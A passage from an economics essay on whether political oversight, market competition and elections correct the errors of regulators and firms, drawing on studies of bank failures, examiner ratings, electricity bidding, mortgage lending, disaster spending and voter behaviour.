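Over the whole period, failures were almost as common before elections as after them. Liu and Ngo attribute this to the two financial crises, which produced 2,822 of the failures. More of those happened to come before elections. Outside the crisis years, failures were 39 per cent rarer in the year before an election than in the year after.

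To include the crisis years, they estimated each bank's chance of failing in any quarter from 1976 to 2010, allowing for its capital, its bad loans, the local economy and the calendar year. Of the 22,230 banks in the sample, 1,966 failed. State-chartered banks were about 45 per cent less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor. If elections made no difference, chance would still produce an estimate this large about one time in eighteen. Other statistical methods gave reductions of about 20 to 65 per cent.

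Liu and Ngo then repeated the test on banks that had always held a federal charter. Governors have no authority over these banks, so a governor's election should not affect them. Liu and Ngo found no statistically significant effect and took this as support for their explanation. But the estimated reduction for federal banks was about 38 per cent, nearly as large as for state banks. It fell short of significance because it was less precise, and the small gap between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. The test therefore does little to show that governors were responsible.

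If both kinds of bank did fail less often before elections, the local economy may be the reason. Governors like to spend before elections, and the spending could keep borrowers solvent for a few months. Liu and Ngo controlled for income growth, employment and the state's budget deficit, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

Liu and Ngo expected politicians to delay fewer bank failures in a crisis, because politicians can blame the national economy and badly damaged banks are hard to keep open. But after controlling for economic conditions, they found that the drop in failures before elections was larger in the crisis years than in the whole sample.

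Their strongest evidence of political influence comes from comparing states. When the governor's party controlled both houses of the state legislature, failure was about 43 per cent less likely before an election. These states accounted for the whole average effect. Partial control made no detectable difference, which fits Cooper and Kovacic's model, where a regulator bends less when overseers with different aims share power over her. Close elections, which ought to make politicians more anxious, had no clear effect in the state comparison.

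For politicians, a rescue is also an alternative to delay, because a rescued bank keeps its charter and stays open, which spares the governor an embarrassing closure. Outside the crisis years, the FDIC rescued 82 banks in the year before an election and 47 in the year after. The table counts these rescues as failures.

Liu and Ngo were following an earlier study by Brown and Dinç of 164 banks in developing countries, 40 of which failed between 1994 and 2000. Liu and Ngo report that the earlier study found failure about 70 per cent less likely in the year before an election. Forty failures is a small number, and regulators were not the only people who could prevent a bank from failing. Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues, in *The politics of bank failures in Russia*, cite evidence that state-owned banks increase their lending faster than private banks before elections. That lending could rescue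 a struggling borrower, and so also rescue a private bank that the borrower owes money to.

The best test of political pressure would change only a politician's power over a regulator. Del Angel and Richardson (2022), in *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability*, found something close to this in the Progressive Era, the period of American political reform in the early twentieth century. After governors began supervising bank regulators who had been independent, bank failure rates fell during election campaigns for governor. A spending boom before every election does not explain why this pattern appeared then, because it would also have helped banks when regulators were independent. But something else about banking or elections could have changed in the same years.

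### The same bank under two supervisors

A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of the smaller banks, usually every twelve or eighteen months. Both rate banks on the CAMELS scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (extreme concern).

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used the rotation to compare how the two supervisors rated the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Banks can normally choose a more lenient regulator by changing their charter, which makes it hard to tell whether lenient regulators produce weak banks or attract them. Under the rotation, a fixed schedule, rather than the bank, determines which supervisor examines it next.

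Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 per cent. Federal examiners also made 69 per cent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades. The average rating therefore worsened under federal examiners and partly recovered each time state examiners returned. On net, federal examiners downgraded about 7 banks in every 100 at the first examination, and state examiners then upgraded about 5 in 100. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

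The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) objected to an early draft of the study, pointing out that state and federal examiners share their findings, often attend each other's meetings with a bank, and can change a rating between examinations. These are good reasons to doubt that the ratings are independent. But cooperation should bring the two supervisors' ratings closer together, so it does not explain why they kept differing in the same direction.

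Other researchers cannot easily check the result, because the ratings are confidential. Two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve System at the time, and a critic quoted in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* complained that this biased the work. The critic did not show that the numbers were wrong, which would be hard to do without access to the ratings.

Agarwal and colleagues compared examiners and found that state examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was weak. Local unemployment explained more of the difference between examiners than any other factor they tested. They did not observe any politician pressing examiners. A governor may have asked for leniency, or examiners who live in the state may have worried about local jobs without being asked. Shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. They found no support for corruption as an explanation,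 including examiners' hopes of later jobs in the industry.

### Errors without a politician

The same study is evidence that regulators make systematic errors of their own. If two supervisors apply identical rules to the same bank and one is regularly harsher, at least one of them is probably misapplying the rules. CSBS denies this, arguing that rating a bank requires judgment and that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate. State examiners know local conditions and can sometimes fix a weak bank's problems without a downgrade.

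Agarwal and colleagues found that a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if its state examiners had been much more lenient than its federal ones. This suggests that the state examiners underestimated the danger, or saw it and hoped that it would pass. It does not show which psychological bias, if any, was responsible. An examiner who thinks clearly may still miss the danger if she lacks the training to value a portfolio of property loans. She will then err in the same direction at every bank with such loans, and reducing psychological bias will not correct the error.

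State supervisors also describe an error in the opposite direction. CSBS writes that when the whole industry is deteriorating, public scrutiny of regulators leads to "a bias to downgrade", and examiners find it harder to keep a bank's rating at 2 than to lower it to 3. This resembles availability bias, but some of that scrutiny comes from politicians. An examiner who becomes stricter after a crisis may therefore fear a hearing as well as another failure, and no one could tell from her ratings alone which fear made her stricter.

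CSBS also accuses federal regulators of leniency towards the largest banks. When the FDIC's board met in November 2008 to discuss a rescue of Citigroup, the bank's rating for liquidity (its ability to find cash) was still 3. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, asked how that could be, since the bank's federal supervisor was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks for lack of funds. John Dugan, who headed that supervisor, answered that the rating reflected the bank's expected condition after the rescue. Bair replied that the FDIC did not rate other banks that way. Dugan's explanation is compatible with either a mistake in his reasoning or a choice to avoid alarm at a dangerous time.

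Some apparent errors by officials are decisions made by legislators. American law, for example, requires a company to show that its drug is safe and effective before selling it. An official who seems too cautious in demanding more evidence may be obeying that law, even if patients would be better off under a different one. Voters may also object more to harm from an approved drug than to equal harm from an untreated disease. An economist who counts the two equally will see a bias in the official's decision, even if the official is applying the public's values accurately.

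This reply is weaker for bank examination than for drug approval. Both bank supervisors use the same scale, so a difference in the law cannot easily explain why one is harsher. The reply is stronger when a critic compares an agency's policy with the one he would have chosen.

### Pressure or democratic control

Even researchers who agree that politics affected a decision may disagree about whether anything improper happened. In the 2012 draft of their banking study, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of state regulators' leniency to capture by the industry. In the 2013 version, they attributed it mainly to concern for the local economy and to limited resources, although the gap between the ratings was about the same size in both versions.

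Mehta and colleagues also changed their interpretation. In 2017 they wrote of "self-serving political intervention" and linked it to lobbying, campaign contributions and business connections. The later abstract given by Srinivasan (2019) lists special interests alongside ideology and the interests of voters and constituents, so the favourable merger reviews could also reflect politicians representing their constituents. A representative who speaks up for two thousand employees in her district is doing part of the job they elected her to do. If she speaks up because the company paid for her campaign, she may use the same words, and the agency's file will not show which reason she had.

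To separate pressure from democratic control, we can ask whose wishes the agency followed. In 1977 the FTC's Senate subcommittee was well to the left of the Senate as a whole, with an average score of 57 compared with 46, where higher scores are further left. Two years later it was well to the right of the Senate, with a score of 26 compared with 38. An agency that followed the subcommittee faithfully would have reversed its policy, although the Senate's views had changed only a little. Weingast and Moran blamed the committee system for giving a few legislators so much control, and they opposed reforms that would tie agencies even more closely to committees.

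Another test is whether the agency's decision conflicts with a law the legislature has passed. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which regulators had let insolvent lenders stay open, Congress limited their discretion with a 1991 law that required the FDIC to take control of a bank once its capital fell below 2 per cent of its assets. Liu and Ngo found that the drop in bank failures before elections was about as large after this law as before it.

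In January 2009, the FDIC tried to seize AmTrust, a savings bank in Cleveland. A local congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure, and the bank stayed open for another eleven months. Voters had elected both men, but the requirement to close such banks came from Congress as a whole. The congressman could have proposed amending it, and would then have had to defend the change in public.

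If bank closures slow before an election and pick up afterward, that also suggests politicians are trying to control what voters know when they choose. A public that wanted weak banks to stay open would presumably still want this the week after the election. In the states where one party held complete power, Liu and Ngo found fewer failures before elections but more at other times, which is what postponement would produce. An approaching election is supposed to make politicians attend to voters' interests, but it is less useful to voters if it only leads politicians to hide bad news until after the vote.

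### From a changed decision to public harm

Most of these researchers measured what agencies did, but seldom how it affected the public. Weingast and Moran showed that the mix of FTC cases changed with the subcommittee, but we can't infer from this whether borrowers got cheaper loans or shoppers paid less. For merger reviews, researchers would have to follow prices for several years after each deal. If prices rose no faster after the mergers of well-connected companies than after others, the favourable treatment may have been unfair to competitors without costing consumers anything.

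Delaying a bank's closure might help, since some weak banks recover, but at AmTrust the delay looks expensive. The bank's common equity, the shareholders' cushion against losses, fell by $667 million in about a year, to $276 million, and its failure eventually cost the insurance fund $2 billion. The bank was already in trouble when the FDIC first tried to seize it, so closing it then would also have cost the fund something. The politicians who intervened are responsible only for the difference between that cost and the $2 billion.

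Agarwal and colleagues come closest to measuring harm. States with more lenient regulators had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay federal money lent to them during the 2008 crisis. The FDIC also got worse prices when it sold the assets of failed banks in those states. The rotation of examiners makes the comparison of ratings reliable, but it does not do the same for these comparisons between states. Regulators were more lenient where unemployment was high, and high unemployment causes banks to fail whoever examines them. In the 2013 version, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that inconsistency reduces the effectiveness of regulation, but in the abstract of the version published in 2014, they wrote that it "may" do so.

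They also found that banks' lending grew at the same rate under federal and state examiners, even though banks held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits under federal ones. The usual defence of leniency is that strict examiners make banks cut their lending when local businesses most need it. At least in these banks, during turns that lasted a year or so, strictness did not visibly reduce credit.

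A more direct test of harm from political delay would compare banks that reached the point of closure shortly before an election with equally weak banks that reached it shortly after. If politicians were keeping the first group open at the public's expense, those banks should have cost the insurance fund more in the end. The comparison would have to include banks that recovered, because their recovery is the main thing that could justify the delay.

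## How competition corrects firms, how fast, and which errors it leaves

The town with the salty bread can get better loaves through learning, if the baker changes her recipe, or through selection, if another baker replaces her. Cooper and Kovacic's third premise, that competition corrects firms' systematic errors quickly, holds only if at least one of these works well.

### Learning and selection

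DellaVigna, whom Cooper and Kovacic quote, thought that firms differ from consumers mainly in having more experience to learn from. A family takes out a mortgage a few times in a lifetime, while a bank makes thousands of loans a year and can check which borrowers repaid. He therefore expected firms to come close to maximising profit, except where they have principal-agent problems, in which one person makes the decisions and another bears the results. A salesman whose bonus depends on this quarter's orders may already know that some of his customers will never pay. More data about bad debts won't change what he does, because the shareholders bear the losses.

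Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that trial and error leads a manager to the best policy only if she can tell whether each change succeeded and each step towards that policy improves on the last. If the economy changes in the same month as her prices, she can't tell which change increased her sales. Even in a stable economy, she may stop too early if reaching the best policy would first make her results worse. Alchian compared this to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but might have to go down again to reach the top of the mound.

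Alchian, however, thought that markets could work without learning. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has filling stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road, although nobody planned it. Similarly, firms that happen to suit current conditions make profits and grow, while others shrink. Manne and Zywicki (2014) argue in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* that Alchian anticipated behavioral economics. He accepted that firms can't work out the most profitable course of action, but thought economists could still predict which kinds of firm would survive.

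The firms that survive competition need not be very good, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors to make a profit. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," Alchian wrote. If every baker in town uses too much salt, none of them loses customers to the others over it, and the bread stays too salty until somebody tries a different recipe.

Long survival is weak evidence of good judgment too. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. A million pairs of Parisians toss coins against each other, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. An observer who met only those pairs might think the players in the lead were skilful.

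Selection is also slow when an error is small. Suppose sensible firms grow by 5 per cent a year and biased firms by 3 per cent, and each group starts with half the market. After 36 years the biased firms still have a third of it. A firm that makes a ruinous error may be gone within a year, but most biases cost less than that.

### What practice cures

The best-known evidence that experience can cure a bias concerns the endowment effect, people's reluctance to part with something merely because they own it. If an experimenter hands out two equally popular objects at random, about half the recipients should want to swap. Usually far fewer do. In a 2003 study, John List found no such reluctance among the most experienced dealers in a well-functioning market, who made at least six trades a month and had typically done so for several years. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the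 “Endowment Effect”* (Engelmann and Hollard, 2010) starts from that study.

To explain what the dealers had learned, Engelmann and Hollard distinguished uncertainty about which object one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and suspected that the second mattered more. In their experiment, people forced to make a series of exchanges were no longer reluctant to trade afterwards. But nobody has to trade in an ordinary market, so people who are uneasy about trading will tend to avoid it and miss the practice that would remove their reluctance. Some of List's experienced dealers may also never have minded trading, in which case selection would explain part of the difference.

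Experience does not correct every bias. List also found professional sports card dealers making a "more is less" error, in which people value a set of cards less when a few inferior ones are added. In other experiments, arbitrary numbers influenced people's valuations even when they valued the goods repeatedly in a market.

### Learning to bid for electricity contracts

These experiments concern individuals, but Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, studied how companies learned in a new market from its first day. National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity network, must keep the frequency of the supply close to 50 hertz, so it pays some power stations to stand ready to adjust their output at short notice. Until November 2005 the rules fixed the price. After that, companies set their own prices once a month, and National Grid chose among the offers, considering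 location and precision as well as price.

The 29 companies had unusually good conditions for learning. They could change their bids every month, National Grid published everyone's bids and sales, and demand was fairly stable for the first three and a half years. At first, some companies experimented, some copied others and some left their bids unchanged for months. In sixteen months the average price rose from £3.1 to £7.2 per megawatt-hour.

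Then two power stations that had been bidding too high to win business cut their bids sharply and took business from Drax, the largest seller, which lowered its own bids in response. At the end of 2007, Drax raised its bid for two months, apparently to see whether its rivals would do the same. None did, so it lowered its bid again. By the middle of 2009 the average price was £4.8, and it stayed between £4.3 and £5.1 for the rest of the study. By then, bids were close to those that fully informed, profit-maximising companies would have made. Doraszelski and colleagues conclude that the market took three and a half to four years to settle, about as long as some contested regulations take to get through the courts.

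The companies improved mainly by learning. Power stations that stayed active throughout together held around 95 per cent of the market for most of the period, which left little room for better companies to replace worse ones. Companies learned faster when more money was at stake. In 2006 Drax hired a trader specifically for this market, and its revenue there more than tripled within a year, although prices were also rising. Doraszelski and colleagues cite a study of the Texas electricity market, in which companies with large stakes made nearly optimal bids and small companies did much worse.

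Even so, this is better evidence about inexperience than about bias. The companies' first bids differed widely, some far above the level where the market settled and others below it. Rivals who make opposite mistakes can learn from each other, which they can't do if they all make the same one.

Better bidding did not necessarily help the public either. National Grid had opposed the new market because it expected companies to use their market power to raise the price, and the price doubled within a year. After the companies had finished learning, the price was still well above its starting level.

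### Errors that profits do not reveal

Retail chains have far more data than those power companies had in 2005, but many of them seem to set prices badly. DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow reported in 2019 that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charged nearly the same price for a product at every branch, although customers in some places are much more sensitive to price than in others. They estimated that the median chain lost $16 million of profit a year by not setting the most profitable price at each branch. People in the industry often attributed the practice to managers' inertia or concern for the brand.

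Selection has little effect on an error that nearly every competitor shares. Firms may also have little incentive to learn, because profit changes little near its peak, as in the example of Peltzman's theory. A manager may reasonably doubt that a small gain would justify the cost of a new pricing system and the complaints from customers.

Charging the same prices everywhere may not be a mistake, because lower prices in one town can provoke a local rival to respond. Estimates suggest that electronics chains, which face competition in most places where they trade, earn more with national prices, while a discount chain with fewer nearby rivals would earn more with local ones. Identifying a firm's error requires estimating what it should have done, which is as hard for a shop's prices as for a regulator's decisions.

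Evans (2010) notes in *From the Editor* that economists who compare prices with costs to detect predation, the practice of selling cheaply to drive out a rival, assume that firms maximise profits. If some firms set prices by habit instead, an antitrust official who relies on this assumption could mistake a carelessly low price for predation.

A biased firm can earn more than a rational one. Cooper and Kovacic think this is unusual, but acknowledge in a footnote that Mark Armstrong and Steffen Huck described such cases in 2010. Overconfidence, for example, can raise a firm's profit when it has few rivals and they adjust to its behaviour. Suppose two firms sell the same product, its price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both firms are rational, each makes 30 units and earns 900. Now suppose one firm always expects the price to be 12 higher than it turns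 out to be. It makes 38 units, and its rival, anticipating this, cuts back to 26. The price falls to 36, so the overconfident firm earns 988 and the rational one earns 676.

The advantage disappears if the firm is too confident. If it overestimated the price by more than 45, it would earn less than the original 900. Overconfidence would also gain a firm nothing in a market with many small sellers, because no firm's output is large enough to make the others cut back. This supports Cooper and Kovacic's condition that firms need competition to lose their biases. In a market with only two sellers, a bias can raise a firm's profits, leaving the firm no financial reason to change.

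Customers' mistakes can survive even where competition is strong. Cooper and Kovacic cite a 2006 model by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in which short-sighted buyers ignore what a product will cost them after they have bought it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a printer costs 100 to make and a lifetime's supply of ink costs 20. Manufacturers charge 80 for the ink. Half the buyers pay this because they never thought about ink when they chose the printer. The other half buy another brand for 20 and go to trouble they value at 10. Competition pushes the printer's price down to 70, so manufacturers lose 30 on each careful buyer and make 30 on each careless one.

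An honest company might offer its printer for 100 and its ink for 20, and advertise that its rivals overcharge for ink. A careless buyer who would have spent 150 on a rival's printer and ink would save 30 by switching to the honest company. But once he understands the advertisement, he can save 50 by buying the rival's cheap printer and another brand of ink. The honest company would be paying to educate its rivals' customers, so it has little reason to advertise.

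This example is consistent with the premise that competition corrects firms, because none of the manufacturers makes an error. But it counts against a claim that Cooper and Kovacic use to support their conclusion, that "marketplace performance directly measures consumer benefit". Profits depend on what people buy, and people sometimes buy things that are bad for them. Evans gives the example of a merger between fast-food restaurants, which could raise prices and so benefit customers who would otherwise eat too much.

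### When other people bear the harm

Lucas and Tasić (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice and the Law*, argue that people have less reason to be rational in politics than in markets. Voters, politicians and officials know that other people will bear most of the consequences of their decisions, whereas consumers and investors make choices that mainly affect themselves. But many business decisions affect people who neither own the firm nor buy from it, so they cannot respond by withholding purchases.

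Suppose a firm can save 10 by skipping a safety precaution, but skipping it imposes an expected harm of 50 on people living nearby. The firm's profit rises by 10, while the firm and its neighbours together are worse off by 40. The decision looks right in the firm's accounts, and it was right for the owners financially.

Learning can then make matters worse. A manager might take the precaution because she greatly overestimates the chance that an accident would ruin her firm. After several years without an accident, she realises she was too worried and stops. She has corrected her bias, as Cooper and Kovacic would expect, but her neighbours are now in more danger.

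Selection can also harm the neighbours. A manager who takes the precaution out of conscience has costs 10 higher than her competitors'. With little competition, she could pay for it out of her profit. In a very competitive market she may have no profit to spare, and if she raises her prices, customers who don't know or care about the precaution will buy elsewhere. Competition helps to correct errors that cost the firm money, but it makes it harder for a firm to spend its own money to avoid harming others.

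The law can change the firm's calculation. If the firm expects courts to make it pay for more than a fifth of the harm it causes, the precaution becomes the cheaper choice. But a firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the expected harm of 50 comes from a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do 5,000 of damage, and the firm is worth only 800. It can lose at most 800, so its expected payment is 8, and it still gains by skipping the precaution.

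A law requiring insurance could help if insurers can check whether a firm is careful and charge careful firms less. A single neighbour who knew about the danger could also pay the firm 10 to take the precaution and be better off by 40. Such a payment is much harder to arrange among ten thousand people who each bear a small share of the risk, and impossible if nobody outside the firm knows about the danger.

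### Mortgage lending before 2008

Profits can also mislead a firm about its own interests if losses take years to appear. In the early 2000s, many American mortgage lenders relaxed their standards and lent more to people with poor credit records, small deposits or no proof of income. While house prices were rising, a borrower who fell behind could usually sell the house or take out a new loan, so the lenders lost little. House prices peaked in 2006. New Century, one of the largest lenders to people with poor credit, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history.

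To see how lenders could have gone wrong for so long, suppose a careful lender earns 1 every year, whatever happens to house prices. A reckless lender earns 3 in a normal year but loses 40 in a crash, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. On average, the reckless lender loses 1.3 a year. But there is a 53 per cent chance of no crash in the first six years, in which case it will have earned 18 while the careful lender earned 6.

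Six good years are only weak evidence that reckless lending is safe. Suppose a manager starts out thinking that the yearly chance of a crash is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 2 per cent. After six years without a crash, she should consider the lower figure about 63 per cent likely and put the chance of a crash next year at 5 per cent. At that risk, reckless lending would earn 0.85 a year on average, still less than the 1 from careful lending. A manager who looks only at the profits so far will conclude that reckless lending is three times as good as careful lending.

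Even a manager who works this out correctly may find it hard to stay careful, because her company loses business to reckless lenders every year until the crash, and its shareholders may replace her or sell the company before then. In these conditions, selection removes careful lenders first. It removed many reckless lenders in 2007 and 2008, but only after they had made millions of loans.

Many of the people who made the loans had little reason to worry about a crash. Brokers often earned a fee for each loan they arranged, and lenders sold many of the loans to investors who had never met the borrowers. This is the principal-agent problem that DellaVigna listed as an exception. When borrowers defaulted, people who had neither arranged nor bought the loans were also hurt. Homes near empty houses lost value, and workers in unrelated industries lost their jobs in the recession that followed.

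Defenders of markets can object that government had weakened market discipline. Deposit insurance gave savers little reason to care how their bank lent money, and some creditors of the largest institutions expected a government rescue. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress had created to support mortgage lending, could borrow cheaply because investors assumed the government would back their debts. These policies probably led some companies to take more risk. They explain less about New Century, which had no insured depositors and went bankrupt without a rescue.

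Lucas and Tasić also expect arbitrage to limit the effects of irrationality in private markets. In principle, investors who notice others' mistakes can profit by betting against them, and their bets move prices closer to the correct level. A few investors bet against risky mortgages as early as 2005. They had to pay for those bets for about two years before making money, and some of their clients tried to withdraw their funds in the meantime.

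## What elections tell politicians and regulators

People who live near a dangerous factory cannot correct its owners by shopping elsewhere, but they can vote. Most voters do not elect regulators, so their votes influence a regulator only through the politicians who oversee her. Cooper and Kovacic doubt that this helps, describing these overseers as "transparent middlemen" who turn voters' biased preferences into demands on the regulator. If this account is right, elections could make her errors worse.

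### From a bad outcome to a better regulator

Suppose a food safety agency inspects too few dairies and more people fall ill. Before an election can correct the agency, voters have to notice the illness and blame the politician who oversees the agency. They then have to care enough to change their votes, despite the other issues in the election. The overseer, or whoever defeats him, then has to change the agency's policy or replace its head. If each of these steps happened four times in five, independently of the others, all four would happen about two times in five. The overseer may act before anyone votes, but only if he expects voters to notice the illness, blame him and change their votes.

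Voters can take an error into account only if its effects are visible before they vote. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, the president every four and each senator every six. Food poisoning becomes apparent within a summer, whereas a merger may take years to raise prices. Politicians may also delay bad news until after the vote, as governors may have done with bank failures.

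If voters blame the wrong politician for an error, he loses his seat and the one responsible keeps his. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, show how handing decisions to an agency can make it harder for voters to tell whom to blame. In their model, a legislator can set a policy himself or leave it to an expert official, and he considers how each choice will affect the next election. Under some conditions, delegation gives him plausible deniability, because he can tell voters that the expert chose the policy.

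Even voters who blame the right politician may not vote against him, because of the bundling that Stigler described. In the US midterms of November 2026, a voter cannot support her representative on taxes and oppose him on dairy inspections. The politician overseeing a regulator may therefore lose no votes over an error that harms each voter only a little.

The regulator can be replaced only at the last step, and an election result is a poor guide to whether that should happen. A baker whose bread doesn't sell knows that the problem has something to do with her bread, but a president who loses an election cannot tell from the result which of his many policies lost him the votes. His successor may therefore keep a head of the food agency who was doing badly, or dismiss one who was doing well.

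### Disaster relief and disaster prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied government spending on disasters, its effects and how voters responded. They combined county records of disaster damage and federal spending in the United States with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief and preparedness. Relief meant grants made after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood defences, training and planning for earthquakes.

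Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at different elections, allowing for national changes over time. When preparedness spending rose by 1 per cent over two presidential terms, damage in the next term was about 0.1 per cent lower. Damage was so much larger than spending that the extra 1 per cent, which cost $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage, or about $7.37 for each dollar spent. A levee lasts longer than one presidential term, so they added the later benefits, reduced for interest and wear, and reached a total of about $15 for each dollar.

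The estimate's margin of error runs from under $2 to about $13 of benefit per dollar within one term. The estimate is also an average, so the next dollar would achieve less if the government had already built the most useful defences.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. They detected no reward for spending on preparedness, and their estimate of its effect was slightly below zero. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. They estimated that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Federal spending also favored relief over preparedness.

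| Federal spending per person in the three years before the election | 1988 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | $5.00 | $68.18 |
| Preparedness | $1.41 | $0.53 |

The preparedness figures leave out grants to fire departments, which grew after the September 2001 terrorist attacks. Including them raises the 2004 figure to $3.55, about a twentieth of what the government spent on relief.

Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that short memories explain this. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term, when he could most easily claim the credit. Who received the money mattered more, since voters rewarded payments to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so Healy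 and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward a government that paid them to strengthen their roofs.

Comparing counties would also miss a nationwide reward for preparing well. If people throughout the country admired a president for it, his party would gain everywhere at once, and the method would count that gain as part of the national mood.

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, made flood prevention popular for a while. The following year, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood defences. Support was even higher in Los Angeles, which most of the spending would not directly protect. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their main concern. The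 second question allowed only one answer, which explains some of the fall but probably not all of it.

### Punishing leaders for bad luck

Voters who ignore prevention might still correct a government afterwards if they punished it only for damage it could have prevented. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters often fail to make this distinction. Their best-known example comes from the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Achen and Bartels (2018) report in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* that three-quarters of the rooms in the shore resorts were empty in high season. In November, President Woodrow Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the four shore counties than Achen and Bartels would have expected from his 1912 results and the vote elsewhere in the state.

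In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) examined all 97 fatal shark attacks recorded in the United States from 1872 to 2012. On average, the president's party lost about half a percentage point in the county where an attack happened, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. They also compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state elections with no shark attacks. In 32 per cent of these elections, the gap between the two groups of counties was at least as large as New Jersey's. The usual statistical test found a significant effect in 27 per cent of them, rather than the expected 5 per cent or so.

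Achen and Bartels reply that they never expected every shark attack to change votes. The attacks of 1916 ruined a holiday season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. In two other historical cases where nobody blamed the incumbent, they found no sign that voters punished him. They also defend leaving out Essex County, where the Democratic boss had opposed Wilson in 1912, making Wilson's vote that year a poor baseline for 1916. Including the county makes the estimated effect slightly larger but less precise.

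They are less convincing about the elections without shark attacks. They object that the coasts of Texas and New York differ from the interior for familiar political reasons, and that this does not prove the sharks had no effect. But Fowler and Hall did not need to prove that, because if coastal and inland voters often diverge by 3 points for other reasons, a 3-point gap in 1916 is weak evidence that sharks caused it. Political scientists are still arguing about the case, most recently in *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026).

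The wider claim has support beyond the shark attacks. Achen and Bartels also studied droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century and concluded that voters "punish most of the time", a finding that Fowler and Hall did not address. In *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting*, Healy and Malhotra (2010) found that tornado damage reduced the vote for the president's party, although their earlier study of relief spending had found no clear effect of disaster damage in general. *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* disputes another famous finding, that voters reward politicians when the local college football team wins, and Fowler and Hall call that finding a probable false positive.

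*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2023) argues that sensible voters might also respond to events that no politician caused, because a disaster can reveal how well a leader prepared. Suppose a town's voters think their mayor is 60 per cent likely to be competent and his challenger 50 per cent. In a flood, a competent mayor's levees hold nine times in ten and an incompetent mayor's five times in ten. If the levees fail, voters should cut their estimate of the mayor to 23 per cent and elect the challenger. If the levees hold, the estimate rises to 73 per cent and he wins, as he would have done without a flood. Mayors of flooded towns therefore lose 26 per cent of elections and mayors of dry towns lose none, even though voters don't blame mayors for the flood itself. The explanation applies less well to the shark attacks of 1916, which the president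 could do little to prevent.

### Doing what voters believe is right

Elections can also change policy before voters judge it, because politicians try to guess what voters will approve. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, asked when a society should let voters dismiss the people who make its decisions. Voters can't see which officials share the public's aims. Elections help them remove those who don't and give the rest a reason to behave well. Maskin (2010), in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, notes that officials may also behave well because they want to leave a legacy, but that this is not always enough. Elections do harm when they tempt officials to pander, or do what voters believe is right when the officials know it is wrong.

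Suppose a mayor must decide whether to close an old bridge. Voters think there is a 60 per cent chance that closing it is right. The mayor has read the engineers' report and knows whether it is, but voters will not find out until after the election. They favour a mayor who closes the bridge, because they expect a mayor who shares their aims to make the choice that is more likely to be right.

Let G be what she gains from doing what she thinks is right, R what she gains from holding office for another term, and δ the weight she gives to the future. If the bridge is safe, keeping it open earns her G now but costs her the election. Closing it loses her G now but wins her a second and final term, in which she can enjoy office and follow her own judgment. She panders if

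δ(G + R) > G.

With G = 10, R = 20 and δ = 0.9, a second term is worth 27 to the mayor and doing the right thing now is worth 10, so she closes a safe bridge. A mayor with different aims would close it too, so voters learn nothing from the closure about which kind of mayor they have.

Suppose 70 per cent of officials share the public's aims and the rest always prefer the wrong choice. Pandering officials copy the voters and so, like them, are right 60 per cent of the time. Officials who can't be dismissed, whom Maskin and Tirole call judges, are right 70 per cent of the time. If voters were right 80 per cent of the time, pandering officials would do better than judges, but the city could do as well by holding a referendum.

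Elections work better when officials care less about keeping their jobs. If R is zero, every mayor follows her own judgment in her first term. Out of 100 mayors, 54 make the popular choice and are re-elected, and 42 of them share the public's aims. Voters dismiss the other 46, including 28 who also share the public's aims but made a correct, unpopular decision. After newcomers replace those 46, the share of correct decisions rises from 70 to about 74 per cent.

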